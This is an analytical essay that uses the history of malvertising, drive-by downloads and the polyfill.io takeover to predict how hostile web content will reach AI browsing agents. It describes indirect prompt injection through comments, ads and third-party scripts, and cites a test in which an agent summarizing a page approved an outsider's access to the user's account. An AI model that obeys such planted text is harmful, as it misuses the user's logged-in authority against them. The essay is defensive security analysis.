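# What the history of malvertising and drive-by downloads predicts for browsing agents

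## How web pages are assembled, and how browsers and agents are attacked through them

Malvertising is the use of online advertising to deliver malware, scams or other attacks. A drive-by download is malware that reaches a computer because a browser loaded a page, without the user's knowledge or consent. Attackers were using both by 2006, and both exploit the fact that a site usually supplies only part of the page its visitors see. A browsing agent is an AI system that reads web pages and acts on them for a user, by clicking, typing, buying and sending. It loads the same pages a person does. Some agents control an ordinary browser from outside, while others are built into an agentic browser such as Perplexity's Comet or OpenAI's ChatGPT Atlas. The more closely attacks on agents resemble attacks on browsers, the more agent designers can learn from the web's experience with hostile pages. The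 easiest way to compare the attacks is to load the same page for a person and then for an agent.

### A page loads for a human reader

When a reader opens an article on a newspaper's site, the newspaper is the first party, meaning the site the reader chose. Its server sends a document containing the article's text and the addresses from which the browser should fetch everything else, such as photographs, a script that counts visitors, and a script from an advertising network. The counter's operator and the advertising network are third parties, meaning anyone else whose code or content appears on the page. Readers' comments are harder to classify because strangers write them, but they arrive from the newspaper's own server, so the browser treats them as the newspaper's.

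The *Third Parties* chapter of the 2025 Web Almanac, a yearly survey of the web, found at least one third party on more than nine in ten pages. The median desktop page made 83 requests to third parties, and the median among the thousand most popular sites was 129. Third parties also load other third parties, in chains with a median depth of three. These counts are a lower bound because some sites relay third-party traffic through their own servers. In *What It Is, Not What It Says*, Iqbal (2026) crawled the landing pages of 1,270 popular websites and traced every element (each paragraph, image, link or button) to the party that created or changed it. Third parties accounted for 22.7% of elements on the average page and 34.3% on the average news page.

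Browsers keep all these parties apart by origin, which is the scheme, host name and port of a web address. Under *The Web Origin Concept* (Barth, 2011), the internet standard that defines the term, two addresses share an origin only if all three parts match, so the encrypted and unencrypted versions of a site are different origins. The same-origin policy is the browser rule that stops a script from one origin reading another origin's data. A page may still generally send information to another origin, because otherwise links would not work. The policy is meant to let people visit untrusted sites without those sites interfering with their sessions on honest ones, according to *Same Origin Policy*, a wiki page of the web's main standards body, W3C.

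A third party's authority on the newspaper's page depends on how the newspaper includes its content. An image has no authority. An advertisement in a frame, a region of the page that holds a separate document, keeps its own origin, so it can run scripts inside the frame but cannot read the article around it. A script that the newspaper imports directly runs with the full authority of the newspaper's page, wherever the script came from. The visitor counter is such a script, so it can read and rewrite the whole page. A comment should have no authority, because the newspaper strips out any code before publishing it. If the newspaper does this badly, a stranger's code runs with the site's authority, a flaw called cross-site scripting.

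According to Barth, a document that imports a script declares its trust in whatever the address returns. This trust doesn't expire. *The Ghost In The Browser* (2007), by Provos, McNamee and colleagues at Google, describes a web page that had used a free visitor counter since June 2002. The counter worked as expected for about four years, then began attacking the page's visitors in 2006.

Ad syndication, the resale of ad space from one network to another, requires a site to trust even more companies, because each resale gives another one control over part of the page. In December 2006, Provos and colleagues traced a banner on a video-sharing site from one large American advertising company to another, then to a smaller American company, then to a Russian one, and finally to a server whose code installed several pieces of malware. The researchers thought the companies at the start of the chain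 were very likely unaware of the malware.

### Exploiting the browser, or deceiving the person

The same-origin policy protects websites' data from one another, but the browser enforces it, so it does not help when the browser itself has a flaw. The browser's code still processes an advertisement confined to a frame, and in the 2000s plugins for video and animation did too. Provos and colleagues found scripts that checked the visitor's browser, plugins and operating-system updates, then requested an attack to match. If the attack succeeded, malware was installed and running after the visitor had merely opened a page. This approach suited attackers because firewalls and home routers had made personal computers hard to reach from outside, whereas a browser fetches the attacker's content itself.

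When attackers could not find a flaw to exploit, they deceived the user. One common trick was a page that posed as a video player and offered a "missing" component that was actually malware. The infected computer's software had worked as designed, because the user had asked it to run a program. A software update stops an exploit on every machine that receives it, but it does much less to protect someone who has decided to run the file. Attackers have used malvertising both to deliver exploits and to deceive users.

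### The same page loads for an agent

Now the reader asks a browsing agent to open the article and summarize it. The agent consists of a large language model (LLM) and a harness, the ordinary code that connects the model to a browser. *SPIDES* (Zverev, Kim and colleagues, 2026) and *The Agent Clicks Approve* (Hossen, 2026) describe the same loop. The harness passes the current state of the page to the model. The model chooses an action, such as clicking, typing or going to another address, and the harness carries it out in the browser. This repeats until the task is complete or the agent needs the user. Agentic browsers also keep an interaction history, which *Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers* (2026) describes as a record of the user's instructions, the agent's observations and its responses at each step. The model draws on that history, so text from one page can affect what the agent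 does on the next.

The model receives the page as text, a screenshot, or both. To produce the text, the harness uses the page's underlying structure or its accessibility tree, a description that browsers generate for assistive technology such as screen readers. The harness gives each element an identifier, and the model names the identifier of the element to click. With a screenshot, the model gives coordinates instead. Iqbal points out that engineers built all of these views for other users and purposes, and that once the harness has turned a page into text, an advertisement and the site's own checkout button are both just text. The model has no reliable way to tell who supplied each line.

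The agent can also act as the user on other sites where the user is logged in. After someone logs in, a site recognizes the browser by its cookies, small pieces of data that the browser attaches to each request. An agent working in that browser sends the same cookies, so the site treats its clicks as the user's. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes the Atlas agent as viewing pages, clicking and typing inside the user's browser, "just as you would". An agent can also run without this access. Willison, a software developer who writes about AI security, quotes OpenAI's description of a logged-out mode, in which the agent doesn't use existing cookies and isn't logged into any account without specific approval.

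In a browser, what a piece of content can do depends on what it is and where it came from, and plain text cannot send a request. But if a logged-in agent reads text on a page and its model treats it as an instruction to send a request, the harness sends it with the user's cookies attached. Stripping code from user comments does not prevent this, because the instruction can be plain text. The browser's other checks depend on a human user. For example, the browser asks before letting a site use the camera, and it shows the site's address so the user can check it.

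In the 2011 standard, Barth warned against a general version of this mistake. Many sites serve untrusted material in forms that carry no authority, so a new browser feature that gives such material authority can create security holes in existing sites. Barth was writing about file types, but an agent that acts on the text of comments is also a feature of this kind, and it can affect the newspaper even if the newspaper hasn't changed its site.

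### Prompt injection and the confused deputy

Prompt injection happens when an AI system reads some content and wrongly follows text in it as an instruction. Here, the term always refers to text that someone has placed in web content, which the research literature calls indirect prompt injection. The term dates from 2022 and echoes SQL injection, an older attack in which a visitor types database commands into a form and a poorly written website runs them. Programmers prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the visitor's input to the database separately, so that the input is never interpreted as a command. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article by David C from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argues that no equivalent exists for an LLM. The model receives a single run of text and predicts what comes next, with no built-in boundary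 between instructions and data. Training and labelling can make the model favour its user's instructions, but the underlying technology still has no such boundary, so David C thinks prompt injection may never be fully preventable in the way SQL injection is.

David C instead proposes a comparison with the confused deputy, a program that someone has tricked into using its authority on their behalf. The name comes from Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988), which describes an incident at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare's staff had given a compiler, a program that translates source code, permission to write in its own directory so that it could record usage statistics. The company's billing records were in the same directory. Users could name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output, and one of them named the billing file. The compiler had permission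 to overwrite that file, although the user did not, and the billing information was lost.

Hardy finds a problem with each obvious fix. The compiler could refuse to write debugging output to that directory, but somebody might have a legitimate reason to put output there. It could refuse the name of the billing file, but the directory held other sensitive files. The underlying problem was that the compiler had authority from two sources and could not indicate which one it was using for a given write. Hardy's solution is the capability, a single token that both identifies a file and grants the right to write to it. A user who wanted output in a file would have to give the compiler a token for that file, and this user had none for the billing file.

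A browsing agent is in the compiler's position. It uses the authority of the user's logged-in session to act on things the page names, such as a button to press or a request to approve. In Hossen's test setup, an agent asked only to summarize a page approved an outside party's access to the user's account because it followed instructions in the page's text.

In cross-site request forgery, an earlier confused-deputy attack on browsers, a hostile site makes a visitor's browser send a request to another site, and the browser attaches the visitor's cookies. Website operators responded by having their servers check that a request came from the site's own form. Hossen observes that this check cannot distinguish an agent from its user, because the agent opens the genuine form and submits it.

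The same-origin policy does not close this gap either. It restricts scripts, but it does not stop a person from copying an account number from one site and pasting it into another, and people give agents this kind of task. Roesner and Kohlbrenner (2026) conclude in *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy* that where an agent can reach several origins, the policy is only as strong as the agent's resistance to prompt injection. Some harm also occurs within a single origin. Zverev and colleagues give the example of an agent that posts a user's private account details in a public comment on the same site.

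### Shared routes, different targets

Hostile content reaches agents by much the same routes it took to reach browsers. In 2007 Provos and colleagues listed four: poorly secured web servers, user content, advertising, and third-party widgets such as visitor counters. *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) gives Google's list for its own agent: malicious sites, third-party content in frames, and user-generated content such as reviews. *Ads for Agents* (2026) notes that attackers can buy ads through ordinary ad delivery to put malicious content in front of web agents. The difference is how much the browser's rules restrict each route.

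| Route | What holds it back in a browser | What changes with an agent |
|---|---|---|
| A hostile or hacked site | Software updates close the flaws it exploits; the same-origin policy guards other sites' data | The attack needs no software flaw, and the agent can carry data between sites |
| An advertisement in a frame | The frame cannot read the page around it | The harness may hand the model the frame's text alongside the page's own |
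| A third-party script, such as a visitor counter | Very little, since it runs with the site's privileges | The model may take text that the script writes for the site's own |
| A comment or review | The site strips out code | Plain text passes through |

The risk from comments and reviews changes the most when the target is an agent instead of a browser. An attacker could use them against a browser only if the site failed to strip out code, but an agent may act on an ordinary sentence on a well-run site. Third-party scripts are a less obvious problem. Browsers attribute whatever these scripts write into a page to the first party, and Iqbal found that this standard attribution misses 58.7% of third-party elements. An agent that trusted everything attributed to a newspaper would therefore also trust a lot of third-party content.

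The target of the attack also differs. A drive-by download exploits a software bug, which the maker can fix, while prompt injection exploits the agent's ability to read text and act on it, which is the agent's purpose. Second Thoughts' *We're In the Windows 95 Era of AI Agent Security*, an essay from 2025, compares agents to Windows 95, on which any program could do anything to any file. Microsoft could block particular viruses but could not fix the design, and it eventually moved its users to a different system. The essay adds that engineers in 1995 already knew how to build a secure operating system, but nobody knows how to build a comparably secure AI agent.

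Attacks that deceive the user are in some ways a closer precedent for prompt injection than drive-by downloads are. Like a drive-by download, prompt injection doesn't require the user to click on anything, but it works by misleading the agent reading the page, as the fake video player misled people. If that is right, the record of patching browsers is less useful for protecting agents than its success might suggest. More depends on measures that still worked after a person or program had been fooled.

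So it matters whether a defence, old or new, recognises bad content or limits what content can do. Blocklists of dangerous sites, scanners that inspect advertisements and classifiers that look for injected instructions all depend on recognising bad content, and they fail when they classify it wrongly. The same-origin policy, sandboxes and site isolation limit what content can do. A sandbox keeps the process handling web content away from the user's files and system, and site isolation gives each website its own operating-system process so that a compromised page cannot read another site's data. These limits apply to every page, whether or not it is malicious. Patching belongs in the same group because it closes a flaw to all content, without anyone having to identify the attacker.

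Some measures for agents combine limits with judgment. Parker describes a classifier in Chrome that checks each page for prompt injection, but concedes that it cannot flag everything. Chrome's designers also plan to restrict the agent to origins relevant to the task, with a separate component judging which origins are relevant. They keep untrusted web content away from that component so that a hostile page cannot directly influence its decisions.

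Both approaches have drawbacks. *AI Injection Attacks*, a 2025 post on text/plain, the blog of a Microsoft browser-security specialist, explains why recognizing good and bad sites is not enough. The set of bad sites grows constantly, and even good sites carry comments and advertisements from strangers. Limiting access, meanwhile, makes an agent less useful. Browsers could keep a framed advertisement from accessing the user's mail with little loss, because an advertisement doesn't need it. But an agent without access to the user's data and credentials cannot do the post's example task, which is to book a restaurant table, order flowers and email a reminder to the user's wife.

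## What crawls of the web showed about how attacks reached browsers

A blocklist's effectiveness depends on how much hostile content reaches visitors through ordinary sites. The first good evidence came from crawls, in which a program visits many pages and records what they do. Google was well placed to run one because it already stored copies of most public pages for its search engine.

### How Google searched for harmful pages

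Provos and colleagues began their study in March 2006 and reported on the following twelve months. They called a page malicious if it caused a drive-by download, regardless of what the installed software did afterwards. To test a page, they opened it in a real browser and watched the computer, which would have taken far too long for billions of pages. They therefore first used an automated scan of Google's stored copies to find pages with features common to attacks, such as a link to a server already known to distribute malware. This cut several billion addresses to a few million.

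Internet Explorer opened each remaining page on a virtual machine, a simulated computer that the researchers could discard after use. Other software logged everything the browser fetched and every change to the machine's files, settings and running programs. Several antivirus programs scanned what the browser had fetched. If a new program was running after the visit, a drive-by download had probably occurred.

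The team examined about 4.5 million addresses this way. About 450,000 of them launched drive-by downloads, and another 700,000 looked malicious on weaker evidence. The rate of one in ten applies only to pages the filter had already picked out, not to the web as a whole.

*All Your iFRAMEs Point to Us* (Provos, Mavrommatis and colleagues, 2008) covers a larger run, from January to October 2007. By then the filter was scoring about a billion pages a day and passing about a million of them to the virtual machines, which ran an unpatched version of Internet Explorer. A page counted as malicious if it changed the machine and delivered something that at least one antivirus program recognized. Of 66.5 million addresses, 3.4 million, on 181,699 sites, met both conditions.

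The true number was probably higher, because the filter caught only about 60% of malicious pages at the setting the team chose. A further 3.4 million addresses changed the machine but were not flagged by any antivirus program, and the researchers labelled these "suspicious". Some were probably harmful too, since even the best antivirus program in the team's tests recognized only about 70% of suspected malware.

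About 1.3% of Google searches returned at least one of these malicious pages. Of the million addresses that appeared most often in search results, about 6,000 belonged to sites that were malicious at some point during the study. Adult pages were riskier than other pages, but far more of the harmful pages were in ordinary categories, so someone who avoided adult pages would still have been exposed to most of the harmful ones.

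### How the attacks got onto ordinary pages

The 2007 paper by Provos and colleagues gives examples of attacks that arrived by four routes: poorly secured servers, user content, advertising and third-party widgets. Attackers most often broke into servers through flaws in the software that ran forums or similar features. Visiting one compromised forum left the test computer running more than 50 malicious programs. A single break-in could affect many sites. When attackers compromised a very large hosting company, every site there that the researchers checked by hand was spreading malware.

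In the 2008 paper, 38% of the harmful sites that ran Apache, a common web server program, reported a version with known security flaws. This fits the idea that neglected servers were an important route, but the evidence is indirect. Provos and colleagues give no figure for harmless sites, whose servers may have been just as neglected.

Attackers also used user content to reach browsers. Some bulletin boards let visitors post working code, and attackers wrote programs that added thousands of harmful posts to them. Among the widgets, the most instructive case is the visitor counter that became malicious in 2006, which exploited a flaw Microsoft had described in a 2003 security bulletin. According to the bulletin, an attacker would first have to entice the user to a website the attacker controlled. The counter made this unnecessary because it delivered the attack through unrelated sites that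 users had chosen to visit.

Some site owners took part knowingly. From October 2006, one organization paid them to put its attack code on their pages, at $7 per 10,000 visitors.

The researchers couldn't say how many pages each route accounted for, so the four observed routes can't be ranked by frequency. When a malicious address appeared on only one page of a site, any of the four could explain it, and according to the 2008 paper, even inspecting the site by hand might not reveal which one was responsible.

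Whatever the route, most compromised pages contained only a pointer to attack code, which was usually on a separate server that the 2008 paper calls a distribution site. The 181,699 harmful sites led to just over 9,000 distribution sites, the busiest of which received visitors from more than 21,000 sites. Attackers could update an attack everywhere by changing one page, but defenders could also stop it on thousands of pages by taking down one server.

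### Advertising reached more people than its share of sites suggests

Advertising was the only route that could be clearly traced. For every harmful page, Provos and colleagues reconstructed the sequence of servers that the browser had contacted on its way to the malware, and checked it against a list of about 2,000 known advertising networks. If any of those networks appeared, they counted the page as a case of harmful advertising. Their 2008 paper reports the results in the section *Drive-by Downloads via Ads*.

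On average, advertising networks were involved in 2% of the harmful sites. When the researchers weighted each site by how often it appeared in Google's search results, the share rose to 12%. So a site that delivered malware through advertising appeared in those results about six times as often as the average harmful site. Advertisers pay to be on popular pages, and an attacker who gets an advertisement accepted reaches the audience of those pages without breaking into any of them.

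The advertising cases also came in short spikes. One party controls an advertisement that runs on many sites, so a harmful one can appear on thousands of them almost at once, then disappear from all of them when the network removes it. A compromised server stays harmful until its own administrator notices and repairs it, and administrators do this at different times, if at all. The researchers observed that the other routes had a more lasting effect, but this contrast rests on the shape of their weekly figures. They left the lifetimes of malware networks to later work and did not measure how long individual sites stayed harmful.

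On 75% of the sites that delivered malware through advertising, the ad had been syndicated, or resold, through several levels. In half of the cases, the browser followed more than six redirections before it received the malware. In the paper's example, a Dutch radio station's page showed a banner from a German advertising site. The banner led to a prominent American advertiser, then to two Dutch ones in turn, then to a script in Austria, and finally to an Austrian server that installed several programs designed to download more malware.

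The business was more concentrated than such chains suggest. The researchers counted 55 advertising networks in the syndicated cases, and five of them appeared in about three-quarters of the delivery sequences. Four of the five were usually at the beginning or in the middle of a sequence, passing visitors along. The fifth delivered the malware itself in almost half of its incidents. A few companies could therefore have stopped much of the traffic, and researchers went on to study how well these companies filtered their advertisements.

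### How safety declines as parties are added

Long chains are hard to trust because the chance that every party is safe falls as parties are added. Suppose that *n* parties can put content on a page, that each is safe over some period with probability *p*, and that their failures are independent. Then all of them are safe with probability *p*ⁿ. With *p* = 0.99, that probability is about 0.94 for six parties and 0.74 for thirty. The same calculation applies if the parties supply the page side by side instead of in a chain, as long as any one of them could deliver an attack.

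Independence means that one party's failure doesn't change the chance that another will fail. Advertising networks share customers and resellers, so their failures are sometimes linked. Without the independence assumption, the probability that all thirty parties are safe could be anywhere from 0.70, if no two ever fail at the same time, to 0.99, if they always fail together.

The calculation also assumes that every party is equally reliable. In their 2007 paper, Provos and colleagues argued that a party deserves less trust the further down the chain it is, because the site owner chose only the first one. If three of the six parties are each safe with probability 0.99 and the other three with probability 0.95, the chance that all six are safe falls from 0.94 to 0.83.

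In *The Chain of Implicit Trust*, Ikram, Masood and colleagues (2019) loaded the front pages of nearly 200,000 popular sites and recorded which third parties loaded content from which others. About half of the sites loaded something from a party they hadn't included themselves. The longest chain, on a Russian news site, had 38 levels, but it consisted of an advertising company and an IT site repeatedly loading each other, so assuming 38 separate parties would greatly exaggerate the risk.

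The simple calculation is too optimistic in other respects. Ikram and colleagues classed a third-party domain as suspicious if at least ten of 68 antivirus tools flagged it, for anything from careless handling of private data to malware. Only 1.2% of domains met this test. The median site loaded 27 outside resources. If each had come from a different domain picked at random, the chance of including at least one suspicious domain would be 1 − 0.988²⁷, or about 28%. But the researchers found that 73% of sites loaded something from a suspicious domain. Sites do not pick domains at random. A small number of third parties appear on a large fraction of the web, so a single bad one can affect many sites.

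### Imported scripts remained a route

Websites still import scripts from other hosts, although plugins for video and animation have largely gone. For *You Are What You Include*, Nikiforakis, Invernizzi and colleagues (2012) visited more than 3.3 million pages on the 10,000 most popular sites. They found that 88% of the sites imported at least one script from elsewhere, and some relied on as many as 295 hosts. They also checked archived copies of the same sites and found that, among those with usable records, 24% had added a new outside script in 2001, compared with 45% in 2010.

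In the larger sample that Ikram and colleagues studied, 91% of sites imported outside scripts. The newest broad measurement is the 2025 Web Almanac, which uses data from a crawl in July of that year. The median number of third-party domains on a page had fallen since 2024, but the number of requests to third parties had risen. The Web Almanac suggests that some third parties have become harder to see because sites increasingly relay third-party traffic. The fall in domains is therefore weak evidence that sites now trust fewer outsiders.

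A script from an honest supplier can still become dangerous. Nikiforakis and colleagues recount that in December 2011 attackers broke into the site that distributed qTip2, a popular add-on for web developers, and that the site gave out a malicious version for 33 days.

Browsers can check that a script hasn't changed. The site's developer publishes a hash, a short fingerprint computed from the approved file, and the browser rejects any file that doesn't match it. But most scripts change often for legitimate reasons. *What Gets Measured Gets Managed* (Ferdman and Nikiforakis, 2025) cites a study that crawled tens of thousands of domains every day and found that only 11% of script addresses stayed the same and only 3% of scripts had unchanging content. For scripts that change, a developer can list the origins from which the browser may load them. Such a list doesn't help if an approved domain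 expires and a stranger registers it, because the domain is still on the list.

So and colleagues propose a looser check on scripts. It covers properties such as where a script's servers are and which other scripts it loads, and blocks the script for every visitor when these change unexpectedly. In a simulation on 450 domains, the check added a few hundred milliseconds to the first page load.

### The takeover of polyfill.io

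What happened with the visitor counter happened again in 2024, on a much larger scale. A polyfill is a script that gives an older browser a feature it lacks. Andrew Betts built the service polyfill.io at the Financial Times in 2014, according to cside's *Web Supply Chain Attack Explained* (2026), a timeline from a company that sells script monitoring. A site's developer added one line to its pages, and the service sent each visitor a script suited to their browser. Because the script varied by browser, checking it against a fixed hash was impractical.

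In February 2024 a little-known company called Funnull bought the domain, and Betts publicly urged site owners to remove the script immediately. On 29 February Cloudflare, which delivers web traffic for millions of sites, published *polyfill.io now available on cdnjs* (2024). The post offered a substitute copy and explained that every site using the original script now depended on Funnull to keep it safe. Hundreds of thousands of sites kept using the original.

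The malicious files appear in Cloudflare's records from 8 June, according to a second post by Cloudflare (2024). Sansec, a firm that investigates attacks on online shops, publicly disclosed the attack 17 days later in *Polyfill supply chain attack hits 100K+ sites* (2024). It found that the service was redirecting some mobile visitors to a sports-betting site. Users of the script included the academic library JSTOR and the World Economic Forum. The code that researchers recovered only redirected visitors, without exploiting a browser flaw, so the attack was closer to malvertising than to a drive-by download. But the new owner could have served code that did anything a script can do.

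The number of affected sites is disputed. Sansec reported more than 100,000. cside argues that this was only the maximum number of results a popular search tool would display, and puts the total above 490,000. cside sells protection, so it has an interest in a large number, but Censys also found far more than 100,000, detecting 384,773 hosts with the script on July 2, 2024. All of these figures count places where the script was present, and nobody has published a count of the people it redirected.

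Companies that could act for many sites at once responded quickly. On 26 June Cloudflare began rewriting its customers' pages to use the safe copy, automatically for those on its free plan. It did not block the domain outright because, by some estimates, nearly 4% of all websites used it, and many might have broken. The next day Namecheap, the domain's registrar, suspended it. Removing the script from the sites took much longer. Censys made its count five days after the suspension, and cside reports that 61,593 pages still contained the script in May 2026.

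Leftover references to the domain matter if it comes back. Tech Jack Solutions (2026) reported that the domain began responding again in late May 2026 and that browsers loading the script showed visitors a login box. That report needs confirmation, and cside's timeline, updated in September, does not include these events.

In May 2025 the US Treasury sanctioned Funnull for supplying infrastructure to investment scams. *Treasury Takes Action Against Major Cyber Scam Facilitator* states that in 2024 Funnull bought a code repository used by web developers and altered it to redirect visitors to scam and gambling sites, though it does not name polyfill.io.

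Polyfill.io had worked properly for about ten years before it began serving malicious code, even longer than the visitor counter had. A long good record did not predict the attack in either case. The sale of polyfill.io was a much better warning, and it was public four months before Sansec's disclosure.

### What crawlers miss

Crawls can miss attacks because of cloaking, the practice of showing harmless content to reviewers and scanners and harmful content to chosen visitors. In their first study, Provos and colleagues captured one common exploit once, but when they requested it again from the same internet addresses, they received an empty file. The polyfill.io redirect reached only certain mobile visitors, and Sansec found that it skipped site administrators. So although a crawl can establish that a page is harmful, it can rarely rule out harm. cside notes that because polyfill.io built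 a script for each request, a version aimed at particular people may never have appeared in any public scan.

Crawlers also miss content because of ordinary design choices. Nikiforakis and colleagues' crawler identified itself as Firefox, so it missed scripts meant for other browsers. The Web Almanac's crawler does not scroll or click, so it misses third-party content that loads only when a visitor does.

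The crawls included almost no pages behind a login. Google worked from its store of crawled pages, Nikiforakis and colleagues found pages through Bing searches, and Ikram and colleagues loaded front pages. None of these methods reaches an inbox, a private group or an account page. This gap was tolerable for drive-by downloads, because an attack from a public page could take over the whole computer anyway. It is more serious for browsing agents, which do much of their work in their users' accounts.

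The crawls also do not show how many people's computers were infected. The Google team used an unpatched browser to catch as many attacks as possible, many of which would have failed against current software. The 1.3% figure is the share of searches that returned at least one harmful link. Many searchers would have clicked on something else, and Google put warnings on the links it had identified as harmful. Provos and colleagues caution that their totals do not necessarily reflect users' exposure.

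### Predictions about delivery to agents

If hostile instructions reach agents the way malware reached browsers, they should have several properties, and researchers can test for each one using scans of the live web and reports of real incidents.

1. Most of the hostile text that agents meet should be on ordinary sites whose owners did not write it. An agent that avoids disreputable sites would then remain exposed, as careful people were in 2007. The prediction fails if injected instructions turn out to be mainly on sites that attackers built for the purpose.

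2. Advertising should account for a small share of the pages with hostile instructions and a larger share of the occasions on which agents read them. To check this, researchers need to weight pages by how often agents visit them, because a plain count of pages would have understated the advertising problem sixfold in 2007. The advertising cases should also be brief, so a scan on a single day would miss most of them. Hostile comments and compromised pages should persist for longer.

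3. Some attacks should come from suppliers with long clean records, often soon after a sale, a break-in or an expired registration. A list of sites or services that an agent may trust would then become less reliable with age, even if every entry was correct when someone added it.

4. Scans should find less than agents actually encounter. An attacker who can recognize an agent has a reason to send hostile text to it and a harmless page to everyone else. Researchers can measure this by fetching the same address with an agent and with a crawler and comparing the results.

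The concentration of attacks on a few thousand distribution sites is less likely to recur with browsing agents. Attackers used central servers because they had to deliver exploit programs and keep them up to date. An injected instruction can be a sentence on the page, with nothing further to fetch. If attackers mostly work that way, there will be fewer servers whose removal stops attacks on thousands of pages, and cleanup will be more like the slow repair of compromised sites than the quick withdrawal of an advertisement. User content should also account for a larger share of attacks than it did against browsers, since plain text is now enough to carry an attack.

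## Studies of advertising networks: how well vetting worked

Site owners usually don't know which ads their visitors will see, and only the advertising network can withdraw a harmful ad from every site at once. Much of the work of stopping malvertising therefore fell to the networks, which vet advertisers and ads.

### What vetting consists of

Vetting starts with the advertiser. Strict networks ask for identity documents, while lax ones accept a name and an email address. The network then inspects the ad and its landing page, the page that opens when someone clicks. Some checks are simple rules, such as Google's requirement that the address displayed in a search ad belong to the same domain as the page it opens, which Dekker (2025) describes in *Exploring Malvertising Driven by Brand Impersonation in Search Engine Ads*. Other checks require judgment. According to Google's *Gemini is stopping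 harmful ads before people ever see them*, its AI models weigh signals such as an account's age, its behaviour and the pattern of its campaigns. After approval, the network relies on monitoring and users' complaints to find harmful ads it missed. It removes those ads and may suspend the accounts behind them.

Much of the vetting has to happen before the ad is sold. Segura and Boyd (2016) explain in *Uncovering the secrets of malvertising* that opening a page triggers an automated auction for its ad space, which finishes within milliseconds, so nobody can inspect the winning ad before it appears. Some advertisers also keep their ads on their own servers, where the content can change after approval.

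Fraudulent advertisers most often got into advertising networks by opening a new account or posing as an agency for a known brand. Taking over an honest advertiser's account was less common because it required hacking. Some fraudulent advertisers ran harmless ads for a while to build a good record.

### A fake antivirus campaign that passed through DoubleClick

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2012), in *Knowing Your Enemy*, crawled the home pages of 90,000 leading websites from June to September 2011. About 53,000 of the pages carried advertising. The crawler returned to each page every three days and loaded it three times per visit to see different ads. For each ad, it recorded the sequence of servers the browser contacted. It never clicked on an ad, so it missed any attack that began with a click.

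Over two months, one campaign appeared on 65 pages, including the home page of a popular games site. That site requested an ad through Google and DoubleClick, Google's ad exchange. DoubleClick passed the request to a smaller network, which the attackers had set up under a name similar to a legitimate ad company's. The smaller network displayed an ordinary image but also sent the visitor's browser to a page that pretended to find viruses and offered malware that it claimed would remove them. Ad syndication let the attackers deliver their ad directly to the browser without submitting it to DoubleClick for review.

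The campaign rotated among at least 24 ad networks, 16 intermediate servers and 84 fake antivirus sites. Safe Browsing, Google's list of dangerous addresses, flagged four of the intermediate servers, eleven of the fake antivirus sites and none of the ad networks. Cloaking helped the campaign survive. The ad network, the intermediate server and the final site each applied its own test to decide whether to attack a visitor, so an inspector saw the attack only after passing all three. When Li and colleagues later monitored 126 infected pages from various campaigns, 57 of them, almost half, showed nothing malicious to one of the two browsers the team used, so a reviewer with only that browser would have cleared them.

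The DoubleClick case was typical. Safe Browsing and Forefront, a Microsoft antivirus product, together detected 938 malicious paths in the crawl, and 64% of these involved more than one ad network. DoubleClick appeared in 101 of them but connected directly to a malicious server in only eight. In the other 93, the connection came from a company further down the chain, which DoubleClick's checks might never have covered.

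### A detector that ignored the ad's content

Li and colleagues built MadTracer, a detector that examined an ad's path instead of the ad itself. It divided each path into runs of three consecutive servers. It recorded how often each server appeared in the crawl, whether it belonged to a known advertising company, how long its domain registration lasted and whether its address looked suspicious. A learning program then derived 82 rules by comparing known malicious paths with paths that had stayed in use for more than a month, which the researchers presumed to be legitimate.

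The method works because legitimate ads usually pass between established companies. About 15.5% of the known malicious paths included three unidentified servers in a row, compared with 0.23% of the others. Combinations of servers were more informative than single servers. When the researchers applied the same features to one server at a time, more than 85% of the alarms were false. Most of these false alarms came from legitimate ad networks that were new or had unusual addresses, so rejecting every unfamiliar company would have excluded many legitimate ones.

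MadTracer found 15 times as many malicious paths as Safe Browsing and Forefront combined. That ratio overstates its advantage, because attackers rotated their domains and a single infected page could produce many paths. In October 2011, MadTracer flagged 291 pages and the two services flagged 111. Most of the additional paths involved click fraud, in which advertisers pay for clicks that no person made. Click fraud needs no malware, so malware scanners mostly missed it.

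MadTracer wrongly flagged about 0.1% of the pages that the researchers presumed to be honest. Because honest pages vastly outnumber malicious ones, even this low rate meant that about 5% of the paths it flagged, and 11% of the pages it flagged in October, were false alarms.

MadTracer had a clearer advantage in speed, catching malicious paths an average of 10.5 days before Safe Browsing reported them. Campaigns continued for months by moving to new domains, but in the earlier months of the crawl each malicious domain lasted only about three days, so a blocklist this slow would mostly list domains that attackers had already left.

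### Differences between networks

For *The Dark Alleys of Madison Avenue* (2014), Zarras, Kapravelos and colleagues collected 673,596 different ads over three months and judged about 1% of them malicious. They crawled a broad selection of popular and obscure sites but added pages that an antivirus company had already seen behaving maliciously, so the 1% isn't a rate for the whole web.

The labels also have limits. Of the 6,601 ads that the researchers counted as malicious, 4,794 were labeled that way because a domain that served them appeared on more than five blacklists. Antivirus programs confirmed a malicious program or Flash file in only 99 cases. Because blacklists list domains rather than individual ads, this method can miss attacks from new domains and mislabel harmless ads from domains with a bad history. Requiring more than five blacklists reduced the number of mislabeled ads but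 probably increased the number of missed attacks.

Even so, the networks differed so much that labelling errors are unlikely to explain all of the variation. At some networks, more than a third of the ads were malicious, while others had none. Larger networks generally did better, which Zarras and colleagues attribute to better filtering. But one network that supplied almost 3% of all the ads was responsible for a substantial share of the malicious ones.

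Keeping to popular sites offered little protection. The 10,000 most popular sites showed 82% of the malicious ads, but they also showed 77% of all ads. Attackers seem to have wanted as many viewers as possible, with little preference for any kind of site.

A site that dealt only with a reputable network could still receive ads from a less reputable one, because networks resold ad space. A network buys the space as if it were an advertiser, then auctions it again as if it were the site. Some harmless ads went through as many as 15 auctions and some malicious ads as many as 30, but only 2% of the malicious ads went through more than 15, so a limit of 15 would have stopped few of them. In the long chains, reputable networks took part in the early auctions, but the last ones typically involved only networks that the researchers had caught serving malicious ads. This may be because the less reputable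 networks bought space that the larger ones had failed to sell.

### A protection that no crawled site used

In the browsers of 2014, an ad in a frame couldn't read the page around it, but it could redirect the whole tab. A reader with many tabs open might later return to a fake login page without noticing the change.

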